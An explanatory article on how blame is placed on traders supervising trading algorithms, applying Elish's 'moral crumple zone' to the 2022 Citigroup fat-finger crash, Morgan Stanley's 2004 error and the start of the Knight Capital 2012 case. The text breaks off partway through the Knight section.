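# Blame placed on traders when supervised trading algorithms fail

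## What it means to supervise a trading algorithm and to be blamed for it

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, says in its 2026 guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

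A supervising trader launches, configures or watches a trading algorithm but does not choose its individual orders. When the algorithm or the system around it fails, employers, regulators, courts and newspapers look for somebody to hold responsible, and the supervising trader is easy to find. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the European Commission's detailed rules for algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order it sends to a trading venue. Identifying the person behind an order does not establish whether that person could have prevented the failure, which depends on what they could see and do at each stage of the order's life.

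### One order, from the screen to the exchange

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, traced one such path in detail when it fined Citigroup's London broker. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concerns a trader on a desk that traded baskets, which are groups of many shares bought or sold in one instruction. The trader clicked past a pop-up of 711 warnings.

Traders on that desk entered orders and followed their progress in software called an order management system. To create an order, the trader typed the code of an index and entered the size of the basket in one of two fields, one for the notional value, which is the total money value of the order, and the other for the number of units of the index. The trader also picked an execution strategy. A trader has the most control at this stage, when they can see the whole order and can change any part of it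 or discard it before it reaches the market. Even here, though, someone else has designed the screen and decided which totals and warnings the trader sees.

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market. For all financial instruments, the European Commission requires price collars that stop orders outside a set range, limits on order value and volume, and a cap on the number of messages a firm may send to an order book. It also requires an execution throttle, which counts how often a strategy has repeated and disables the system at a preset number until a designated staff member turns it back on.

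Whether a trader can override a failed check depends on its type. The clearest definitions are in the *Final Notice* (2024) to the same firm from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. A hard block stops an order that crosses a threshold, and the individual trader cannot override it. A soft block is a warning that the trader can override to let the order proceed.

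A hard block therefore moves the decision from the trader to whoever chose the threshold, perhaps years earlier. The firm can still release a blocked order, but under the EU rules it may do so only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified the release and a designated person has authorised it. Soft blocks leave the decision with the trader. After a failure, the log will show that a warning appeared and that a particular person dismissed it, but it will not show that nobody had installed a hard block.

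An order that passes these checks goes to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market over time. On the Citigroup desk the basket became a set of parent orders, one for each share, and the algorithm cut each parent into child orders. A common strategy aims at the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP:

VWAP = Σ(pᵢ × vᵢ) / Σvᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of each trade in the market over the chosen period, and vᵢ is the number of shares in that trade. To get a price near that average, the algorithm trades more when the market is busy. If 12% of a day's volume usually changes hands in the first half hour, the algorithm trades about 12,000 shares of a 100,000-share order in that time.

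The trader no longer chooses anything at this point, but can watch the trades come in and cancel what remains. If the algorithm slices a mistaken order into small trades over a whole day, only part of the damage is done after ten minutes, and a trader who notices by then can stop the rest. An algorithm that trades its full size within a second leaves no time for this. Other people also have some control at this stage. Citigroup's system could suspend individual orders in mid-execution, and a team in the technology division had the authority to release them again.

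Some firms require a trader to approve an algorithm's orders before they are sent. This is one form of what engineers and regulators call a human in the loop, where a person must approve, or can stop, what an automated system does. ESMA still classes this as algorithmic trading because a program has already determined some of the order's parameters. The trader can veto the order but has much less control over it than someone who composed it.

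Last, a smart order router passes the child orders to exchanges and other venues. An exchange has its own limits and may reject an order and return it to a person who may know very little about it. The PRA describes a case from May 2018. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which meant Citigroup would buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit per order, so the exchange rejected both.

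The desk that monitored rejections saw only the rejected purchase. It split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2,000,000 shares, back into the closing auction with no limit on price. The second part missed the auction, and nobody on the desk saw the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The lone purchase drove the closing price up, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The people on the desk had the power to act and used it quickly, but they did not know that the two orders belonged together. Their monitoring screen did not link the orders or rank its alerts by size, and the trader had not told them about the connection.

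### Watching and stopping

Once an order is live, a supervisor monitors orders and alerts in real time to catch faulty trading. The European Commission assigns this job to both the trader in charge of the algorithm and either the risk management function or an independent control function that does not report to that trader and can challenge them. The firm's systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it, but the rules set no time limit for the human response, requiring only that it be "timely". Because two parties are monitoring, at least two could be responsible for a missed alert, and a firm that investigates afterwards has some choice about whom to examine first.

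The most drastic tool is the kill function, which cancels an algorithm's live orders and stops it from sending more. EU rules require a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues, and to have a policy on how its staff use that power. Completed trades stand, and the firm must deal with whatever position they leave. A trader who cancels half a basket of orders may leave the firm exposed to the price moves that the basket was meant to offset. Stopping an algorithm on suspicion can therefore also lose money, and the trader will have to explain those losses too.

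After a trade is executed, only post-trade controls remain. The European Commission describes these as a way to monitor a firm's market and credit risks. They can prompt a shutdown but cannot undo the trades that triggered them.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied what happens to people who supervise automated systems when those systems fail. She took the term from car design, where a crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation.

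Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone has three parts. First, the person had only limited control over the automated system's behaviour. Second, that person is blamed because he or she was the nearest operator, while designers, managers and regulators with as much control or more go unnoticed. Third, this misplaced blame "protects the integrity of the technological system", which keeps its reputation for soundness. The third part distinguishes a moral crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating. Elish allows that all of this can happen by accident.

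Elish's first case is Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish objects that the headline left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had put up with a faulty filter for weeks, though she does not deny that the operators made things worse.

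Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board, is a harder case for Elish. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall alarm stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the alarm started again. American news coverage led with the pilots' confusion. Yet Elish writes that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, and they formally had control once the autopilot disconnected. If their control was limited, it was limited by the information they had in the cockpit and by their training. Elish's idea fits this crash only if "limited control" includes limited understanding.

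Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that delivered massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the mid-1980s after technicians typed in commands quickly and wrongly. Plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer and its software rather than the technicians. Elish explains the difference partly by timing, since the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong, and the machine had plainly not worked as designed.

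At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the automation worked more or less as specified. Certification can make it more likely that operators are wrongly blamed in such cases. US aviation regulators treat an autopilot as functioning correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot is left to blame. Blame is therefore probably most misplaced right after a very public failure in which the operator visibly did something and the software met its specification, and failures in markets often become public within minutes.

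### How the courts treated the pilots and the safety driver

Elish wrote about cultural blame, mostly in the United States, and left legal liability aside, although she suspected that press accounts influence official findings. The later history of two of her cases gives some idea of how far cultural blame and legal liability can diverge.

French investigating judges dismissed the Flight 447 case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, and a higher chamber revived it in 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's court of appeal, reversed that judgment, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the legal maximum.

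*Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris' summary of the faults it found, expressly rejects Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident. Most of the faults concern what the pilots could see or had learned. In the court's view, Airbus should have made the cockpit display explain the cause of the failure within seconds, introduced a new stall-recovery procedure sooner, and warned airlines faster. The court also found that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made too little use of their reports of similar icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

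DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone, but the ruling came seventeen years after the crash and was not final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued the same day, Airbus announced an appeal to France's Court of Cassation and noted that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions. Air France also said it would appeal.

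In the other case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. When Elish wrote about the case, criminal charges were still only a possibility. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was first charged with negligent homicide, then pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

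The car's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but had not classified her correctly. Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to step in. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, nonetheless named the driver's failure to watch the road as the main cause, with Uber's weak safety procedures and oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that Uber should have kept a second employee in the car.

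This looks more like Elish's pattern, since the driver was convicted and the company was never charged. But a driver who looks up can brake, and the two sides disputed how limited the driver's control was. Because the driver pleaded guilty, that question never went to trial.

Blame in finance similarly takes separate forms, and a trader can be blamed in one but not another. Journalists can name a culprit within hours, without meeting any standard of proof. An employer can dismiss a trader or withhold a bonus, usually in private. Regulators fine firms and ban individuals under written rules, often years later. Courts hear civil claims for compensation and criminal charges, with criminal convictions requiring the strictest proof. Experiments that ask people to divide blame between a human and a machine are mainly evidence about the first form, blame by onlookers. The claim that a trader is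 a moral crumple zone is too vague to check unless it includes the form of blame and the date.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers and lawyers normally hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person had some control over it and knew, or was in a position to know, what was going on. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that people who build and use AI systems meet these conditions less obviously than usual. A machine may then cause harm for which no human meets the conditions for being responsible. This is known as the responsibility gap, and it raises the worry that nobody will answer for the harm, whereas Elish worries that the wrong person will.

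A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same accident. In Elish's account, operators "absorb" responsibility where gaps open up, so the crumple zone is one way an institution closes a gap, and an unfair one. Large systems are prone to this because many people contribute to each result, which is known as the problem of many hands. In trading, one person writes the algorithm, another sets its limits, a third approves the screen, and the trader presses the button.

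Porter and colleagues draw a useful distinction for trading between four senses of "responsible". A trader who launches a faulty algorithm is a cause of the loss, though rarely the only one. The trader in charge of an algorithm also has a role with duties attached. Legal liability and moral responsibility are separate senses, each with its own conditions. Much unfair blame comes from treating "she pressed the button" or "it was her job to watch" as enough to show that "it was her fault". Under their test for a fair role, which rules out some of this blame, a duty must be practically achievable with the abilities and support that the person actually has. A duty to take over a self-driving car instantly fails the test, and a duty to read several hundred warnings in a few seconds presumably would too.

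Safety researchers Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that accidents in complex systems have several contributing causes and often can't be traced cleanly to an operator's error, and that current AI safety practice tends to push responsibility down to front-line developers and users. Their argument has much merit, but blaming the system for every failure would also excuse a trader who ignored a plain warning despite having ample time and a working cancel button. Porter and colleagues want their framework to show both when some people are overloaded with responsibility and when others evade it.

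### Five questions for the market failures

Whether a trader was overloaded or evasive depends on the facts of the case. Four market failures are documented well enough to examine this: Citigroup in 2022, Knight Capital in 2012, Everbright Securities in 2013 and the Flash Crash of 2010. The same five questions apply to each.

- What could the supervisor see?
- How long did they have?
- What could they stop?
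- Who had set the limits and screens?
- What did each party bear afterwards?

The first question is about the supervisor's knowledge, and the next two are about the supervisor's control. The fourth is about other people's control, since someone else's decision may have limited what the supervisor could do. The last covers every form of blame placed on the trader, the firm and its managers, because a fine on the company and a ban on an individual are different burdens even when they result from the same trading. Elish's term fits a case when the supervisor had little knowledge or control, other people had limited that control, and the supervisor still took most of the blame while the system's reputation was unharmed. It does not fit if the supervisor had a clear view and time to act, or if the firm took the punishment.

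## Citigroup, May 2022: a mistyped order and 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, share prices in continental Europe fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The main Swedish index dropped by about 8%. Nasdaq, which runs the exchanges in Stockholm, Copenhagen and Helsinki, concluded that Citigroup had been the largest seller in the market and had set off the fall, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. A trader on one of the bank's London desks had meant to sell $58 million of shares but had created a basket worth $444 billion.

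Most of the public record comes from the final notices that the FCA and the PRA issued in May 2024 after settling with Citigroup. Citigroup did not dispute the findings, according to the FCA's press release, and received a 30% discount for settling. The trader was not a party to either settlement. The published account of what the trader saw and clicked is therefore one that Citigroup accepted and that the trader may never have had a chance to correct.

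### Typing 58 million

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells clients products whose prices closely track an underlying group of shares. A client asked to sell 24,800 lots of futures on the MSCI World Index, which covers large and medium-sized companies around the world. Buying them would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. Between 08:47 and 08:54, the trader prepared to sell European shares to offset part of that exposure, starting with $58 million. Bloomberg Law's *The 15 Minutes on the Citi Trading Desk Behind Flash Crash* (2024) reports that the trader was working from home on a public holiday in Britain.

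Traders on the desk could work out the contents of such a basket with an Excel add-in called SOLA, but SOLA was unavailable that morning. At 08:54 the trader went straight into the order management system and picked a ready-made index of European shares outside the UK. The trader then typed 58 million into the field for units of the index instead of the field for notional value. The PRA gives the price of one unit as $7,684.40, so the basket came to:

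58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $445.7 billion

Both regulators put the total at $444 billion. Neither explains the gap, which is under half a percent and changes nothing that follows.

One field on the screen should have exposed the mistake. "Value at benchmark" normally multiplies the number of units by the previous day's closing price of the index. That price came from an outside data feed, the feed was unavailable, and the software substituted a price of −1:

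58,000,000 × (−1) = −58,000,000

The trader looked at this field, saw the digits they expected and clicked "Execute". A minus sign may well have looked right to someone who was selling. The substitute price did more harm than a blank would have, because it made the field repeat whatever the trader had typed, so the field could no longer reveal a number entered in the wrong place. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

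The warning pop-up appeared at 08:56. By the PRA's count, 65 of its 711 lines reported hard blocks and 646 reported soft ones, and the trader could see 18 lines at a time. The most useful line would have been the one on the basket's total value, which Citigroup called the "wave notional". The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on that total, and the basket was more than 4,000 times that limit. But the software lacked the market data to calculate the total, so this was the second check on it to fail because of missing data. The line read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it.

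The pop-up offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the override without scrolling. A "Final Trade Confirmation" box then showed that the basket still held 291 orders, worth about $196 billion in total. The trader clicked "OK". The orders began to reach CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, at 08:56:40, so the trader must have spent at most about 40 seconds on the two boxes.

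### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

Citigroup's automatic controls stopped most of the basket, but none of them checked whether its total size was sensible. The figures below come from the FCA.

| Stage | Stock orders stopped | Value stopped | Stock orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | – | – | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn | 291 | $196bn |
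| Orders CitiSmart did not accept | 7 | $7bn | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspensions during trading | 242 | $163bn | 42 | $24.6bn |

The hard blocks at order entry applied to the order for each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, and five out of six got through. CitiSmart rejected another seven orders because data was missing or the local market was closed for the holiday.

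The other 284 orders went to a VWAP algorithm, which had the rest of the day to sell them in small slices. As it sold, four further controls suspended 242 of the orders. One of these controls applied when a share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived, and it suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Most of the remaining suspensions came from a limit on how fast an order could generate messages.

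These controls reacted to symptoms of the mistake after selling had begun. SIX Exchange Regulation, the supervisory arm of the Swiss stock exchange, criticized most of them in its *Summary of the decision SaKo VI/2023 of November 9th, 2023* (2023) for working only after many orders had already traded. By the end, 283 of the 284 orders had traded in part.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries in just under 14 minutes. That was 0.3% of the mistaken basket and 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The algorithm's slow schedule probably prevented a much larger loss, since $24.6 billion of orders could still have been executed when the trader cancelled them.

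### Who was watching

At 08:48, eight minutes before the order went out, the Algorithmic Service Desk, which monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders, handed over its duties to the Electronic Execution desk because of scheduled leave. The Algorithmic Service Desk was short-staffed, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year despite the firm's efforts to fill it. The Electronic Execution desk normally looked after orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions of internal orders. This desk had also sent half of a client's paired order into the market in May 2018. The FCA describes the cover arrangement as "a general understanding".

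Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46 the monitoring screen displayed 284 information alerts, one for each order, because every order was above $25 million. According to the PRA, one member of the Electronic Execution desk was responsible for that screen, which showed that all the alerts came from a single desk and trader. Nobody passed the alerts on. When prices fell, the Electronic Execution desk answered clients' questions, rang other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. It learned from a senior manager that Citigroup was the cause, after the trader had cancelled.

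Another team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, monitored trading across the whole firm for signs of disorderly markets. Citigroup had set it up in 2018 to meet a regulatory requirement for independent real-time monitoring. The team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts about the basket. The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

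The regulators are inconsistent about which alerts the software removed. In some passages, both write that it filtered out all but eight of the 284 information alerts, and in others, all but eight of the suspension alerts, which the PRA numbers at 234. They probably mean the suspension alerts, since both also report that the team missed 226 suspensions, and 234 − 8 = 226. The difference affects how early the team could have acted, because the information alerts all arrived within seconds of the orders, while suspensions came only once the algorithm was trading.

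The trader found the error while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk system, which the trader opened at 09:07, should have shown an exposure of plus $1.075 billion, meaning Citigroup would gain if share prices rose. Instead it showed minus $800 million, growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to the order screen, saw the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. Neither regulator explains why it took more than one attempt. At the average pace of selling, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

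Nasdaq also called the person Citigroup had registered as its head of trading, who no longer held that job. The exchange needed several more calls to find someone who could explain the selling. According to Finextra, it learned the reason about an hour after the cancellation, and only because it had contacted the bank itself.

### The block that New York had

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached CitiSmart. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. London used the same order software, but the firm had never extended the block there. It added a $4 billion block in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident.

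The software also had a hard block on any order above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that went to exchanges without passing through CitiSmart's algorithms. Orders bound for the algorithms triggered only a soft block, at 30%. The FCA found that the 95% block would have stopped every order in the basket if it had applied to them.

People other than the trader had also set the limits that did exist. The Electronic Execution desk had raised the price-move threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. Citigroup then returned the threshold to 5% and cut the hard limit on each share order from $2 billion to $250 million.

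A $4 billion basket limit only guards against absurdly large orders. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion would still pass, though it would be 67 times what the trader intended and more than Citigroup sold on 2 May. The lower limit on each share order would catch some errors of that size, depending on how many different shares were in the basket. The desk would still rely on the soft blocks and the trader's attention to catch smaller errors.

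Citigroup had heard for years that its trading controls were weak. The PRA raised the problem in its annual feedback in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and in 2020 it specifically criticised a shortage of preventive controls, including pre-trade checks. In August 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody in its European business monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks, and they named the software that the Delta One desk used. They warned that "erroneous orders may be executed" as a result. Three months later, a separate audit of Delta One tested 31 controls, 28 of them manual, and rated only 61% of the 31 effective. In March 2021 Citigroup assessed itself against 11 concerns that the PRA had put to the industry, found weaknesses under all 11, and listed 59 things to fix.

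In May 2021, a software bug disabled several checks, and Citigroup's order router sent one exchange more than a million orders in under half an hour, about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitors did not, because the bug had also disabled the check that would have alerted them.

A 2018 audit of Delta One found that its controls were improving, and the PRA accepts that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems that its own auditors and compliance staff had found before the end of May 2022. None of the warnings the PRA lists was about the missing basket limit itself. But 21 months before the error, the auditors had described how a mistaken order could get past a soft block and disturb a market.

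### Warnings that nobody expects anyone to read

The pop-up gave the trader nominal control, meaning the formal power to stop the order but little realistic chance of using that power well. Spending one second on each of the 711 lines would have taken nearly 12 minutes and required scrolling through 40 screens. The software mixed soft warnings, which the trader could override, with notices of blocks that had already taken effect. It let the trader dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling first.

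The trader probably also had reason to think that such warnings meant little. In November 2020, another Delta One order, a hedge for a $12.5 million basket, had problems after a software update wrongly applied price limits to it. Nobody had told the desk about the update. The limits had appeared in the same type of pop-up, but the trader closed it and sent the order, explaining afterwards that traders often saw the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits.

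This is only one trader's remark about a different warning. Neither regulator reports how often the desk's traders saw soft warnings or how often they overrode them. The bank may not have known either, since its auditors had found that nobody monitored the overrides. When overrides aren't monitored, the firm learns very little from a soft block before an accident, but afterwards it has a clear record that one person clicked past the warning.

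The FCA still thinks pop-ups can work, arguing that a well-designed one makes a trader pause and review the order. This is reasonable if warnings are rare and each states one plain fact, such as the total value of the basket. But even a better pop-up relies on the trader's attention just after it has failed, and traders don't need any discretion over an order thousands of times too large.

### The bank's account and the regulators' account

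In an email quoted in Mellor (2022), *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*, Citigroup said that day that a trader at the bank had entered a transaction incorrectly. The bank added, "Within minutes, we identified the error and corrected it." The statement was accurate but did not say that it was the trader who caught the error. Two years later, The Stack's *A Citi popup showed a trader 711 alerts* noted that the trader had spotted it before the bank's algorithms or risk functions did.

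Press coverage soon turned to individuals. On 10 May 2022 Reuters reported that Citigroup wanted a new senior manager in its Delta One operations. Reuters then recast the story and corrected its headline to make clear that a manager's departure was unrelated to the crash (Cruise, 2022, *Citi looks for new manager in Delta One unit*). In June, American Banker reported, citing unnamed sources, that the trader had added "an extra zero" and that Citigroup had since placed the trader on leave (*Citigroup's fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million*). The bank had so far attributed the trade to human error.

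The extra-zero explanation was wrong, because an extra zero would have turned $58 million into $580 million, and the real basket was more than 700 times larger than that. The difference matters for blame. An extra zero would have been simply a typing slip, but the trader typed the right number in the wrong field and then saw the same number in the field meant to check it, so the screen's bad design also contributed. American Banker did report, however, that Citigroup was investigating why its algorithms had let the mistaken trades through.

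When the UK regulators published their findings in May 2024, they fined only the firm. The PRA called the trader's typing error the immediate cause but held that Citigroup's controls should have stopped the basket. The FCA described the missing basket block as the "gravamen", or core, of the firm's breaches, and calculated its fine accordingly. It took the revenue of the Delta One desks that used the order software from May 2013, the month in which New York got its block:

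£480.8m × 15% = £72.12m; less 45% for mitigating factors and cooperation = £39.67m; less 30% for settling = £27.77m

The PRA started from a single year's revenue and applied a higher rate:

£242m × 25% = £60.5m; less 20% = £48.4m; less 30% for settling = £33.88m

The second fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under its Algorithmic Trading Rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers where one of the PRA's advisers worked. Neither regulator named the trader or penalised a manager in its notice, although the UK's accountability regime makes individual senior managers accountable for defined areas of a firm's business.

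Other authorities also faulted the firm. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, fined Citigroup's European subsidiary nearly €13 million on 24 May 2024, Banking Dive reports. BaFin held the subsidiary responsible even though it had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London. Nasdaq's exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki fined the firm SEK 6 million and €350,000 respectively. The Helsinki committee reasoned that because the mistake was unintentional and could easily recur, it was fair to expect Citigroup's controls to prevent it.

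The Swiss exchange's sanctions commission fined Citigroup 500,000 francs and ruled that a firm must answer for its trader's acts and omissions. The bank sought to overturn the decision in arbitration, then dropped its claims in a settlement that the tribunal confirmed in January 2025. Citigroup agreed to pay the full fine, and SIX Exchange Regulation, the exchange's regulator, agreed to publish only an anonymous summary of the decision. The Standard's *Citi fined by Swiss exchange regulator over 2022 fat finger flash crash* identifies the firm as Citigroup.

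Citigroup kept to its original account. In a May 2024 filing, it referred to an "equity desk trading error" (Bloomberg News, *Citi Says European Authorities Are Scrutinizing 2022 Flash Crash*, 2024). After both the German and Swiss fines, the bank described the matter as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". Some of the press agreed. Sloan (2024), in *Trader's 'fat finger' costs Citi $79 million after U.K. fines bank*, called it one of the costliest typos ever, although the fines were for Citigroup's controls.

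In May 2024 Daily Investor's *The 'fat-fingered' trade that crashed European stocks* reported that the trader had since left Citigroup, but gave no date or reason, so it is unclear whether the trader resigned or Citigroup dismissed them.

### Was the trader a crumple zone?

The bank's public statements come close to Elish's pattern, in which the nearest operator takes the blame and the system keeps its good reputation. They attributed the incident only to one employee's mistake and left out the missing block, the software that replaced a missing price with −1, and the monitoring, all of which were the bank's responsibility.

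The official findings do not fit that pattern. The two UK notices describe the design of the pop-up, the filtered alerts and the empty post in detail, and the firm received all six fines. Citigroup's trading system lost its reputation for soundness, at least among readers of the notices. Elish suspected that early press accounts influence official findings, but there is little sign of that here.

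The trader's control is harder to judge. The missing tool, the misleading check field and the unreadable pop-up were flaws in a system the trader had not designed. But the confirmation box showed a single total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended figure, and the trader could have gone back. Other fields had already shown the true value. The trader also does not seem to have been under severe time pressure, since the algorithm had all day to sell the shares. Clicking "OK" beneath that total was a serious mistake, even if the earlier warnings were useless.

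How serious the trader's mistake in confirming the order was depends partly on how often the confirmation box appeared. If it appeared after every basket, traders may have dismissed it as automatically as the pop-up, and by then the trader believed they had already checked the value. Neither regulator criticises the design of the box. It seems that the trader had a real but brief chance to stop the order, and that Citigroup had had nine years to install a control that did not depend on the trader catching the error at that moment.

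This case also differs in kind from Elish's. Her operators were supervising machines that had run into trouble, whereas here the trader made the first mistake and the algorithm carried out the mistaken order as instructed. The person covering the monitoring screen was closer to Elish's operators, with an unfamiliar duty, 284 alerts in six seconds and a falling market to explain to clients. The public accounts barely mention this person, and the regulators held the firm responsible for the failure.

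### Morgan Stanley, September 2004

A very similar mistake had happened in New York on 1 September 2004. A customer asked Morgan Stanley to unwind part of a swap, a contract whose value depended on a group of shares. The bank had hedged the swap by selling those shares short, so a trader had to buy some of them back. The trader entered an order for 100,000 units of a basket, which should have cost $10.8 million, but the system that built the basket multiplied the order by 1,000, making it $10.8 billion.

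Risk.net's *NYSE fines Morgan Stanley $300,000 for e-trading error and slams bank's procedures* states that Morgan Stanley sent out orders for about 677 million shares and bought around 82 million, worth $875.3 million, before it cancelled the rest. It bought 81 times what it had intended and 8% of the mistaken order, compared with 0.3% at Citigroup. The New York Stock Exchange fined the firm $300,000 for lacking checks on the accuracy of orders and limits on their size, and for poor training and supervision of its traders. Morgan Stanley accepted the fine without admitting or denying the findings.

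In both cases a trader was hedging a client's trade, a number of units became an enormous sum of money, and the authority punished the firm. The Morgan Stanley trader looks less at fault, because the multiplier was built into the system, whereas Citigroup's trader chose the wrong field. After its error, Morgan Stanley set a limit for each trader. A trader about to exceed it would see a red warning light and have to type an acknowledgement before going ahead. This was still a soft block, but it required more of the trader than a single click on a pop-up.

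## Knight Capital, August 2012: a failed software update

Knight Capital Group was an American firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The trouble there began when technology staff installed new software, rather than when a trader entered an order, as at Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. On 1 August 2012, a program that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier started by accident and turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

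The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, settled with Knight's brokerage subsidiary in October 2013. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. As with Citigroup, no employee was a party to the settlement. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) is the fullest public account of the failure.

### An old program on the eighth server

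Knight sent orders to exchanges through a router called SMARS, which received parent orders from the firm's other systems and split them into child orders. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a program for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part.

Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, an unused program in the router. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that tells the router which code to run. An order flagged "yes" would go to the new retail function on updated servers, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

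Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using the program in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop when a parent order was complete, but the defect did no harm for seven years because Knight never ran the program.

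Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. The SEC does not explain why. The technician may have forgotten, misread a list or never received a complete one. Knight did not have a second technician check the work and had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code.

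On 1 August seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. On the eighth, each flagged order started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. The average customer order produced almost 19,000 trades:

4,000,000 ÷ 212 ≈ 18,900

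Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not have. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Rexrode (2012) reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

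### What the staff could see

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began reacting to retail orders that some customers had sent for early trading. Before the market opened at 9:30, it sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled".

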